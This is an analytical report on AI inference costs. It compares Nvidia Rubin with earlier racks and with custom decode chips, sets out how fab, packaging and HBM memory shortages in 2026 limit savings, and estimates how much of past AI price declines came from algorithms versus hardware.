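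Ibarra and colleagues begin by reporting that Rubin delivers five times the performance per dollar of the older GB200 rack. Their detailed comparison shows a smaller advantage at lower speeds. Against a GB200 with software from July 2026, Rubin's tokens are about 1.5 times cheaper at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user and about 3 times cheaper at 200 to 250. Rubin reaches a factor of five over current systems only at 300 tokens per second, where GB200 isn't competitive and the newer GB300 barely is.

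Nvidia claims an even larger gain for Rubin, with ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 running 2025 software. That figure applies at 150 tokens per second per user and covers electricity rather than total cost.

| Rubin compared with | Tokens per second, each user | Advantage per dollar | Advantage per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, July 2026 software | Up to 100 | About 1.5× | – |
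| GB200, July 2026 software | 200–250 | About 3× | – |
| GB300, July 2026 software | 300 | About 5× | 5.4× |
| GB200, 2025 software | Low speeds | Just over 2× | Under 3× |
| GB200, 2025 software | 150 | Nearly 8× | About 10× |
| GB200, 2025 software | 200 | 5× | 6× |

Rubin's advantage over the GB200 is smaller per dollar than in speed because owning a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. To cut the cost per token by a third, each Rubin chip has to produce about 2.9 times as many tokens as a GB200, which is close to the 2.8-fold increase in memory bandwidth.

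The comparison using current software is the relevant one for someone choosing hardware today. Comparing the designs fairly is harder because Rubin's software is still new and will probably improve, as Blackwell's did. The test may also understate Rubin's advantage on larger models and longer conversations, which would make better use of its extra memory.

CoreWeave's results also leave out some of Rubin's new features. The chip can multiply directly with weights of 3.125 bits each, rather than the 4.25 bits of a common 4-bit format. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, this would shrink the weights from 1,488 gigabytes to 1,094, so they would fit in the memory of four chips instead of six. Developers would still have to show that the model works well with only eight possible values for each weight in a block.

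Better serving software might still cut the cost of inference on installed chips by a factor of two or three. Moving from GB200 to Rubin currently saves less than that at ordinary speeds and about as much or more at high speeds.

Jalapeño produces about as many tokens per dollar as Vera Rubin, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI supplied the figures, and the analysts watched some of the tests in its laboratory. Only Rubin used speculative decoding in this comparison, so Jalapeño may have more room to improve. Some of its advantage comes from price rather than engineering, because OpenAI pays Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's.

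### Chips designed for decode

A chip that only runs models can trade some arithmetic speed for bandwidth. Jalapeño does up to 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second and reads 15.4 terabytes per second, or about 870 operations per byte, compared with about 1,600 for Rubin. Because of this trade-off, OpenAI still needs other chips for training.

OpenAI decided against making separate chips for prefill and decode because the ratio of input to output changes during the day and from one generation of models to the next. With two kinds of chip, one kind would often sit idle while requests waited for the other. Jalapeño handles both phases and switches off the parts it isn't using.

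Ma and Patterson propose four changes to decode hardware that are more ambitious than those in a typical new chip. They present these changes as research directions, so most would probably take longer than a typical chip to reach customers.

**High-bandwidth flash** would stack flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM stack of the same bandwidth. That is enough for all of GLM-5's 4-bit weights, and moving them out of HBM would make room for over a third more requests on the eight-chip server from the earlier examples. But reading the weights from a single flash stack would take about 240 milliseconds, so a fast service would still have to spread them over many stacks. Flash also takes microseconds to respond and wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights and documents that rarely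 change, but not the KV cache.

**Processing near memory** puts small processors on separate chips beside the memory, which gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Putting the processors inside the memory chips would give five to ten times, but programmers would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data. GLM-5's 4-bit weights would make at least 6,000 such pieces. With processing near memory, a piece can be as large as 16 to 32 gigabytes, so 13 to 25 pieces would be enough.

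**Stacking memory and logic** shortens the distance data travels. The simpler version adds processors to the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts power use by a factor of two to three. A custom design could raise the bandwidth too. Stacked chips are hard to cool, so designers may have to run the processors slowly. Slow processors matter little in decode, but they would make the chip a poor choice for prefill or training.

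**Faster communication between chips** would reduce synchronization delays. Engineers can arrange the network so that messages pass through fewer switches, or let the switches add up results on the way. Some of these arrangements carry less data per second, which is a disadvantage for training, where chips exchange much larger messages.

Groq and Cerebras tried to do without HBM altogether by designing chips that keep the weights in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor itself. SRAM takes up a lot of space, and Groq's first chip has only about 230 megabytes of it. GLM-5's 4-bit weights would fill roughly 1,700 of these chips, not counting the KV cache. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire wafer. Its third-generation processor has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so the same weights would need nine of them. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew this memory and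 that both companies later had to add external memory.

The startup Taalas builds a single model's weights into a chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. Its first chip, announced in February 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and Taalas claims it generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. At eight billion weights per chip, GLM-5 would need 93 chips.

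Taalas also claims that it can turn a new model into finished chips in two months. Making the wafers for a chip from scratch takes three to four months, but Taalas avoids most of that wait by using the same base design for every model and changing only two layers. The claim is therefore plausible for the manufacturing step, but it doesn't include the time needed to design the base chip or, presumably, to produce chips in large numbers.

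Even if two months is realistic, the operator of such a chip gives up most software-limited cuts. When DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with a cheaper model in September 2026, operators with GPUs could load the new weights onto the same machines, but an operator with V4-Flash built into its chips would have had to buy new chips.

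## How factories, packaging and memory supply limit savings

After tape-out, a chip goes through several factories and then into a data center with enough electricity. In 2026, many of the companies handling these steps had more orders than they could fill, and memory was especially scarce.

### From wafer to working server

A factory builds a chip's circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a mask's pattern onto it, and then remove or add material where the pattern allows. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells the machines that use it. SemiAnalysis estimated that a wafer of TSMC's 3-nanometer generation needs 30 to 35 EUV exposures, so ten machines costing $150 million each could handle only about 15,000 wafers a month. A wafer of the newer 2-nanometer generation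 typically takes 120 days to process from start to finish, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025).

Memory companies make HBM on separate wafers. They thin the finished memory chips, stack 12 or 16 of them, and connect them with vertical wires. A fault in any layer can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers succeeds 98% of the time, 78% of the stacks work. At 99%, 89% work, so raising each layer's success rate by one percentage point yields 13% more working stacks from the same wafers.

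TSMC then places the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring, a form of advanced packaging that it calls CoWoS. After further tests, manufacturers mount the packages on boards and build the boards into racks. The scarcest part limits the output:

finished processors = the smallest of (working processor chips, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per processor, packaging capacity)

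Each Rubin processor has eight HBM stacks. If Nvidia had enough processor chips and packaging for a million Rubins but only six million stacks, it could finish 750,000 Rubins, and extra processor chips wouldn't raise that number.

Packaging is scarce too. TSMC is trying to triple its CoWoS capacity, but demand is growing by about 80% a year, according to t.media. At that rate, demand also triples in less than two years.

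Finally, the racks need a building with power, cooling and network connections. TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that the large cloud companies had planned their power supply five to six years ahead, and that wafers were the tighter limit (summarized in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). That may not hold everywhere. By October, investors were worrying about delays in data center construction, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Where power is the limit, an operator can install new chips only by switching off old ones, so the saving depends on how many more tokens the new chips produce per megawatt.

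### Building more factories

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts" (SemiWiki). That makes three to five years in total.

The table gives dates for some recent projects. Most of the TSMC dates come from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and Focus Taiwan gives the production date for the first Arizona factory. The dates for SK hynix, the South Korean company that makes the most HBM, come from 财联社's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) and Hardware Compass' *SK hynix* (2026).

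| Factory | Work | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first | Processor chips | Construction from 2021, commercial production from late 2024 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second | 3-nanometer chips | Building complete by April 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC, Tainan, Taiwan | 3-nanometer chips | Volume production in the first half of 2027 |
| TSMC, Japan, second | 3-nanometer chips | Volume production in 2028 |
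| SK hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging and testing | Groundbreaking in August 2026, first clean room in October 2028, mass production in the third quarter of 2029 |

The second Arizona factory needs more than a year between the end of construction and volume production, because TSMC has to install and adjust the machines. The Tainan factory will start sooner than the second one in Arizona, but it joins an existing group of factories, so the dates don't show how much faster TSMC builds in Taiwan. SK hynix's Indiana plant will take three years to reach mass production, even though it will get its wafers from South Korea rather than make them.

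A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to become operational, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Companies can get some extra output sooner by reusing equipment and factory space they already have. TSMC is converting machines from its 5-nanometer lines to 3-nanometer work and closing two old factories, partly to free space for advanced chips. It is also trying to get new equipment delivered early. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said supply was still very tight.

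### Why HBM costs more

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers. Standard DRAM usually gets cheaper. Ma and Patterson report that from 2022 to 2025 the price of DDR4, an older standard type, fell by 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. For HBM, both prices rose by about 35% from 2023 to 2025, even though newer stacks had more bandwidth. They attribute the increase to taller stacks and denser chips, which are harder to make and package.

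DRAM density is also growing more slowly. The capacity of a single chip used to quadruple every three to six years, a growth rate of 26% to 59% a year. The latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten years, a growth rate of less than 15% a year.

HBM also needs about three times as much wafer area as DDR5, the current standard type, for the same capacity. Raghu Sreeramaneni, an engineer at the memory company Micron, explained why at an August 2026 conference covered in Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. An HBM4 chip is divided into 256 sections called banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 chip, and HBM gets its bandwidth by running its banks in parallel. This requires many more data paths, more power wiring and room for the vertical connections, none of which stores data. Sreeramaneni said the difference in wafer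 area grows with every generation and that Micron couldn't close it without giving up performance.

According to *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026), HBM takes up roughly a quarter of all DRAM wafers. HBM needs three times the wafer area of standard memory for the same capacity, so that quarter produces only about a tenth of total DRAM capacity. If manufacturers moved another tenth of their wafers to HBM, they would make 40% more HBM and 13% less standard memory. Shifting wafers is quicker than building a factory, but AI servers need standard memory as well.

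### The shortage in late 2026

Contract prices for standard DRAM rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58% to 63% in the second and 13% to 18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. The market-research firm TrendForce forecast another 10% to 15% for the fourth quarter, which would bring prices to about four times their level at the end of 2025. TrendForce expects smaller rises during 2027 (EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*). Together, they would add between 8% and 31% over the year.

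Memory price growth can slow while supply is still short. Tom's Hardware attributes the third-quarter slowdown to limits on how much consumer electronics makers could pass on to their customers. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), citing TrendForce's research, reports that long-term contracts also cap some price increases, and that shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity are holding back server memory.

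Customers have already reserved much of the future memory supply. Contracts with 14 customers cover more than half of SK hynix's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting deals still under negotiation, the company has effectively sold its output through 2029, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Requests for its HBM are more than twice what it can ship, but they may exceed the real need because buyers in a shortage can ask several suppliers for the same memory.

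HBM prices follow with a delay because customers buy HBM under contracts of a year or more. Hart cites a Korean newspaper's forecast that the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack will rise from about $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027. TrendForce's range for 2027, $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, works out to $860 to $1,580 for the same stack.

Competition for wafers probably explains part of this increase. Since HBM takes three times the wafer area per gigabyte, a manufacturer has to charge three times as much per gigabyte to earn the same from a wafer. Tom's Hardware puts HBM's price at about five times that of standard memory, but Hart cites a TrendForce forecast that server DDR5 would close most of that gap by the end of 2026, with the HBM3E generation costing only one to two times as much. At those prices, manufacturers would earn more per wafer from standard memory, so HBM buyers would have to pay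 more to keep their supply.

Nvidia has told large customers that its Rubin and older Blackwell AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, mainly because of memory (AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's 15% AI Server Price Hike* (2026), from a Korean press report).

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the large cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and flash memory will make up 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 of capital spending in 2025, the companies would therefore spend $93 on memory in 2026 and $202 in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall from $105 to $95.

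Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years:

| Source of the forecast | Expected relief |
|---|---|
| CSIS, citing industry forecasts | Shortages through at least 2027 |
| Intel's chief executive | No relief until 2028 |
| Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* | Turning point in 2028, as new factories increase output |
| Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* | Possible glut by 2028 |
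| SK hynix's chief executive | Shortage until the end of 2030 |

Intel's forecast appears in CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. SK hynix knows its order book better than anyone, but it also benefits when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts. Investors are less confident, and Ganglani notes that at the end of October SK hynix's shares were still down by just over half from their mid-year peak because of fears that AI spending will slow. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) also points to the risk of too much capacity later. That would lower prices quickly, but it would depend on factories that companies are building now.

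### Production cost, scarcity and profit

The price of memory has risen much faster than the cost of making it. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4% (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing the research firm Counterpoint). The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high.

In the third quarter of 2025, the memory maker SK hynix made an operating profit of 11.4 trillion won on revenue of 24.4 trillion, a margin of 47%. A year later, Ganglani reports, it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion (about $78 billion), a margin of 80%.

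| Trillion won | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.4 | 104.6 | 4.3 times |
| Operating costs | 13.1 | 21.3 | 1.6 times |
| Operating profit | 11.4 | 83.3 | 7.3 times |

About 90% of the extra revenue was profit. If SK hynix had kept its 2025 margin with its 2026 costs, it would have charged about 40 trillion won for the same products, 62% less than it did. That wouldn't have been an unusually low price, because the 2025 quarter was its most profitable up to then. These figures cover flash memory as well as DRAM, and the margin on HBM alone may be different.

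If all of the cloud companies' memory became 62% cheaper, their capital spending in 2026 would fall by 29%, without any new factories or better machines. But a seller with twice as many requests as it can fill has no reason to lower its prices. Prices will fall when supply grows or demand weakens, though long-term contracts could delay the effect. Software that needs less memory could reduce demand, unless cheaper tokens lead customers to use many more of them.

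Markups at different companies also multiply. TSMC's gross margin was 66% in early 2026, so its prices were about three times its production costs. Nvidia's margin is 75%, so its prices are four times its costs. If both companies earned their average margins on a chip, each dollar of TSMC's production costs would add about $12 to what Nvidia's customer pays. A company that designs its own chips, as OpenAI did with Broadcom, can avoid part of this markup, but it still has to buy wafers and HBM from the same suppliers.

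### How dearer hardware cancels software savings

If software raises output by 20% and the hourly cost of the hardware also rises by 20%, the cost per token does not change.

The table shows the cost per million tokens after different changes in software and hardware cost. It uses the hypothetical server from the first section, which costs $40 an hour and produces 20 million tokens an hour.

| Change in hourly cost | Same software | 1.2 times the output | Twice the output |
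|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $1.67 | $1.00 |
| +9% | $2.18 | $1.82 | $1.09 |
| +20% | $2.40 | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| +100% | $4.00 | $3.33 | $2.00 |

The 9% line roughly represents Nvidia's price increase. Deloitte puts servers at about 60% of the cost of an AI data center, so raising their price by 15% adds about 9% to the total. That would cancel about half of a 1.2-fold software gain, such as the one Patel and colleagues measured on GB200 racks over a period of just over a month.

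How much higher HBM prices add to the cost of owning a chip depends on whether Nvidia adds its margin to them. At $1,300 a stack instead of $600, the eight stacks in a Rubin processor cost $5,600 more. Spread over five years of continuous use, this is 13 cents an hour, or 3.6% of the $3.57 an hour that Ibarra and colleagues estimate for owning the chip. If Nvidia kept its 75% gross margin on the extra cost, it would charge $22,400 more, which is 51 cents an hour, or 14% of that estimate.

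The hourly cost is much less likely to double. Memory accounts for 47% of spending, so its price would have to triple again to double the total.

Companies that already own their servers don't pay the new prices, so they keep their software savings until they need more hardware. Companies that rent may lose those savings if rents rise. Higher prices also make replacing old servers less attractive. If owning a Rubin cost 9% more, its cost advantage at ordinary speeds over GB200s bought at the old price would shrink from about 1.5 to about 1.4 times.

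### What AI could speed up

AI could help most quickly with yield, the share of chips that work. Factories measure wafers at many stages, and software can search those measurements for the causes of faults. If yield rises from 60% to 75%, the same machines produce a quarter more working chips. Hart expects any near-term relief in HBM prices to come from higher yield, not from new factories. But the gains shrink as a process matures, and SK hynix reports that its HBM4 yields are already approaching those of the previous generation.

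Better scheduling could shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory. Van Gerven reports that the Japanese startup Rapidus promises to finish wafers in 50 days instead of the typical 120, and urgent orders in 15, by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. If an urgent wafer can finish in 15 days, an ordinary one probably spends most of its 50 days waiting. Rapidus doesn't plan mass production until 2027, so these are still targets.

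A shorter wait helps a new chip arrive sooner but doesn't by itself increase the factory's output:

wafers in progress = wafers started per day × days in the factory

A factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day has 120,000 in progress if each takes 120 days, and 50,000 if each takes 50 days. Either way, it finishes 1,000 a day once production is steady. To finish more, it needs faster machines, more machines or fewer steps per wafer. Better scheduling can raise output only if the busiest machines sometimes stand idle.

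Memory makers can produce more in the same building by improving their processes. Makers of flash memory have no clean-room space for new lines, but SK hynix's latest process fits 44% more data on each wafer than the one before it, according to SemiAnalysis. AI might help engineers develop such processes sooner, but manufacturers would still have to install new equipment, and DRAM density is improving slowly. The industry association SEMI expects spending on DRAM equipment to grow 29% in 2026, to $37 billion, but says the complexity of new processes is limiting capacity growth (EMSNow).

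Experiments in a factory also take longer than experiments in software. If engineers need a finished wafer to judge a change, they can run only three experiments one after another in a year with a 120-day process, or seven with a 50-day process. They can test many changes in parallel and measure some of them partway through, so AI could help by choosing better experiments and predicting results. But even with AI, there is a limit to how fast chemical reactions and heating steps can run without damaging the wafer.

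Qualification also takes time. Engineers can speed up aging tests by running chips hot, but a common version still lasts 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Customers can sometimes relax their requirements instead. Nvidia reduced the HBM4 bandwidth of its Vera Rubin systems by 13% so that more memory would qualify, according to Nexithon Technologies. When decode is limited by bandwidth, the reduction raises the minimum cost per token by about 15%.

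Davidson and colleagues are optimistic about the results once AI and robots could do all this work. They estimate that each doubling of past hardware research produced about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. They also argue that production would accelerate if robots could build factories and more robots, and they see about an 80% chance that the chip production loop could sustain this acceleration by itself. Before then, improved processes could raise the output of existing factories.

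But Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to automate chip production last, because the work involves many different physical tasks and robotics has advanced relatively slowly. Research on chip production is also harder to automate than software research, because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another and the experiments must be done physically. Their forecast of rapid growth therefore has little bearing on the first year or two after human-level AI appears.

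If AI cut construction time by a quarter, through better planning and some robots, and halved the time needed to reach full output, a new factory would take roughly two to three and a quarter years to reach full output, by Wei's figures, instead of three to five. Any extra supply before then would have to come from factories already under construction and from better use of existing ones. Better yield and scheduling might raise output at existing factories by tens of percent, which is less than better serving software could still save.

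## How much of the past price decline came from each side

The price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen severalfold each year. Most researchers who have split this decline between hardware and software attribute more of it to software. Their estimates depend on which models they include, how they measure chips, and how much of the price they treat as profit.

### The price of a fixed score

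In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark rather than relying on price per token, which is a poor guide because a newer model may use many more tokens for the same task. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's test results, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and come from old copies of the price-tracking site Artificial Analysis.

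The price data cover three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The samples range from 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified to 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond.

They then fitted this equation:

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time in years

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 50% to 75% triples that ratio, and so does going from 75% to 90%, so the two steps count equally in the equation. The coefficient c is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of price for models with the same score. On GPQA-Diamond it is about −1.67, so the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

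That figure covers only "best-value" models because the researchers dropped a model if an earlier one had scored higher for less money. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Models included | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | – |
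| All models | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | – |

The paper's headline claim that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year comes from the first row. The evidence that software engineering lowered prices is very weak, since its interval starts at 0.7 and is therefore consistent with no decline.

### Taking out competition and chips

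Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use the second row to measure technical progress and treat the faster decline among closed models as a sign of shrinking profit margins.

They then remove the contribution of better chips, using an earlier Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year. They make a small mistake by treating this as a 30% fall in cost, so they divide by 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. If a dollar buys 30% more computation, the same computation costs 23% less, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77. On GPQA-Diamond, their method lowers 4.6 to 3.2, but dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5. On AIME, the corrected figure is 3.6 instead of 3.3. Tadepalli repeats the 3.2 for algorithms alongside a hardware gain of 1.3, but the two multiply to 4.2, not 4.6.

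The correction is tiny compared with the statistical uncertainty. The 90% interval around the 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

The next table divides the total price decline for best-value models into three parts, using the corrected hardware figure. Each part's share is the fraction of the price halvings it accounts for. The last row is what remains after dividing the rate of decline for all licenses by the rate for open-weight models, so it also includes any difference in technical progress between open and closed developers.

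| Part of the decline | GPQA-Diamond, yearly factor | Share | AIME, yearly factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.5 | 76% | 3.6 | 52% |
| Hardware | 1.3 | 16% | 1.3 | 11% |
| Competition | 1.2 | 9% | 2.5 | 37% |

The two benchmarks agree about algorithms but not about competition, which makes the competition estimate hard to trust.

### How fast chips have improved

A newer hardware estimate from Epoch AI is higher than 30%. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated performance per dollar by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them.

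Hardware performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of the token prices in *The Price of Progress* come from this faster period. Chips sold in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024, but providers were still serving many customers on older chips, so the gain for the average token was smaller.

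The choice of hardware figure changes the estimate for algorithms quite a lot:

| Assumed hardware gain per year | Algorithms, GPQA-Diamond | Algorithms, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None (all tokens served on old chips) | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 49% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 91% | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Even with the highest of these hardware figures, algorithms account for more than half of the decline in the prices of best-value open-weight models.

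Peak performance probably overstates how much new chips lowered the cost of inference. Epoch AI measures arithmetic performance, but decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. By Epoch AI's measure, Nvidia's GB200 offers about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. When SemiAnalysis ran GLM-5 at 8 bits on chips from the same two generations, the newer chip produced only 1.22 times as many tokens per dollar. Epoch AI's series also ends in 2025, before expensive memory pushed up server prices.

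### Which models to count

On GPQA-Diamond, counting all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones changes the result much more than any hardware adjustment does. Prices across all the models fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than better chips alone should have achieved. After Gundlach and colleagues adjust for hardware, the factor is 0.85 (0.4–1.7), which would mean algorithms got slightly worse. On AIME, counting all the models makes less difference, and the adjusted factor is 1.9 (1.0–3.6).

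Developers may build many models for other purposes, such as fast responses or skills that these benchmarks don't test, so a model that is poor value for answering science questions can still be worth its price for other work.

This is plausible, but the best-value sample has a bias of its own. It excludes any new model that is both worse and more expensive than an old one, so the selection rule alone tends to make its prices fall. Even if the value of each new model were random, the best value so far would keep improving as developers released more models.

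Buyers can choose the best-value model, so the restricted sample is the right one for measuring how cheap AI has become. But the factor of 3 probably overstates how much a typical developer improved in a year.

Estimates of training efficiency, which don't depend on prices, are similar. Tadepalli cites a study of 231 language models in which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. But Tadepalli also cites work by Gundlach's team showing that most of these gains appear only in very large training runs. The gains that don't depend on scale added up to a factor of about 2.6 from 2012 to 2023.

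### Model changes or serving software?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, who also wrote *The Price of Progress*, made an earlier estimate that needed no hardware adjustment. They compared what old and new models cost in mid-2025, when providers could run all of them on the same chips. Among open-weight models with similar scores on a knowledge test, the lowest price fell by a factor of 7 to 28 for each year between releases. A regression on all the models, not only the cheapest, gave a factor of 3 to 4.

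An old model served in 2025 also benefits from 2025 serving software, so this method mostly captures changes in the models. The study also separates the number of weights a model uses per token from the cost per weight, which fell relatively little among the better models. Both results suggest that many of the past savings came from training new models rather than from improving the software that serves them.

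They also found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. Reasoning consists of output tokens, so the price of using models that reason at length probably fell less than the average suggests.

### Why other estimates are so different

The largest estimates come from Epoch AI, which found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond, for example, fell by a factor of 40 per year.

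The fastest declines were measured over very short periods. The 900-fold figure seems to come from GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond, for which the dataset lists four record prices. In May 2024, GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens. By December, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 matched its score for $0.12. The price fell 62-fold in seven months, and the 900-fold yearly rate assumes that it would have kept falling at the same speed. Epoch AI warned that these fast declines were recent and might not last.

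Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower numbers: they count all the tokens a model uses, their data leave out the early years of the market, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason may matter less than it seems. According to a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words, Epoch AI checked six of its trends using token counts and found that the cost of running the tests had fallen about as fast as the price per token. In the trend where the two differed most, one fell 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold.

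In February 2026, Epoch AI called its earlier range less than ideal evidence, partly because it leaves out reasoning models and partly because developers may have tuned small models to the benchmarks or trained them on the answers. Its newer estimate, very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, agrees with *The Price of Progress*. The threefold fall on FrontierMath over eight months equals about fivefold a year.

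*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured energy instead of price. It tested small models on personal computers and workstations, and compared the best combination of model and hardware from 2023 with the best from 2025. Right answers per watt of power rose 5.3-fold, which the paper splits into factors of 3.1 from models and 1.7 from hardware. Right answers per joule of energy rose 18-fold, with factors of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware.

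The hardware's contribution is larger per joule than per watt because the energy used for an answer depends on both the power a chip draws and how long it runs. The newer chip drew somewhat less power and finished each answer about 3.5 times sooner. Models account for about two thirds of the improvement per watt, but less than 40% per joule. The per-joule figure is more useful here because energy per answer is closer to a cost.

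Gundlach and colleagues compare the factor of 3.1 for models with their own figure of 3 times a year, but the 3.1 covers two years, so the yearly rate is about 1.8. It also measures a gain in accuracy, from 23% of questions to 71%, rather than a fall in the cost of a fixed score. Accuracy can't rise much further on this scale, because a perfect model would improve on 71% by a factor of only 1.4. The hardware figure covers a longer period, about five years of chip design, because Nvidia was already advertising the 2023 chip in 2019.

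At the other extreme, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes −0.9% of the fall in token prices to GPU hardware and 103.7% to a residual, which Du interprets as software and model design. But the residual is everything left after subtracting the measured factors, so it also includes lower profit margins and errors in the data. Du doesn't show the calculation. The negative figure for hardware would make sense if Du used the price of a GPU, which has risen, instead of the price per unit of computation, which has fallen.

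Prices also fall much more slowly in Du's data than in the others. Du sorts models into three tiers, mainly by price, and finds that prices fell by a factor of 1.9 a year in the cheapest tier, 1.6 in the middle and 1.2 at the top, where there was hardly any trend. The tiers hide much of the progress because when a new model matches last year's flagship for a tenth of the price, Du's method puts it in a lower tier, and the top tier looks as expensive as before.

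| Source | What it holds fixed | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Test score | Price per token fell 9 to 900 times a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score | Cost of the test fell 5 to 10 times a year |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Level of ability | Cost fell very roughly 5 to 10 times a year |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Set of questions | Right answers per joule rose 18 times in two years |
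| Du | Price tier | Price per token fell 1.2 to 1.9 times a year |

*The Price of Progress* comes closest of these to measuring what a task costs. A factor of about 3 a year is a reasonable central estimate for algorithms, but the interval is wide.

### When new software needs a new chip

All these divisions assume that software can be separated from hardware, which is often impossible because some software is only useful on newer chips. Suppose a provider considers a new chip and new software, and most of the software's benefit comes from a kind of arithmetic that the old chip can't do. The table gives the cost of a million tokens.

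| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | $12 | $10 |
| New chip | $8 | $2 |

Together, the chip and the software cut the cost from $12 to $2, a factor of six. If we count the chip first, it accounts for a factor of 1.5 ($12 to $8) and the software for a factor of 4 ($8 to $2). If we count the software first, it accounts for a factor of 1.2 ($12 to $10) and the chip for a factor of 5 ($10 to $2). Both calculations are correct, but software accounts for 77% of the halvings in cost in the first and 10% in the second.

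Someone who wants to know what software can save on installed chips needs the factor of 1.2, not the average of the two orders, which gives software a factor of 2.2 and the chip 2.7.

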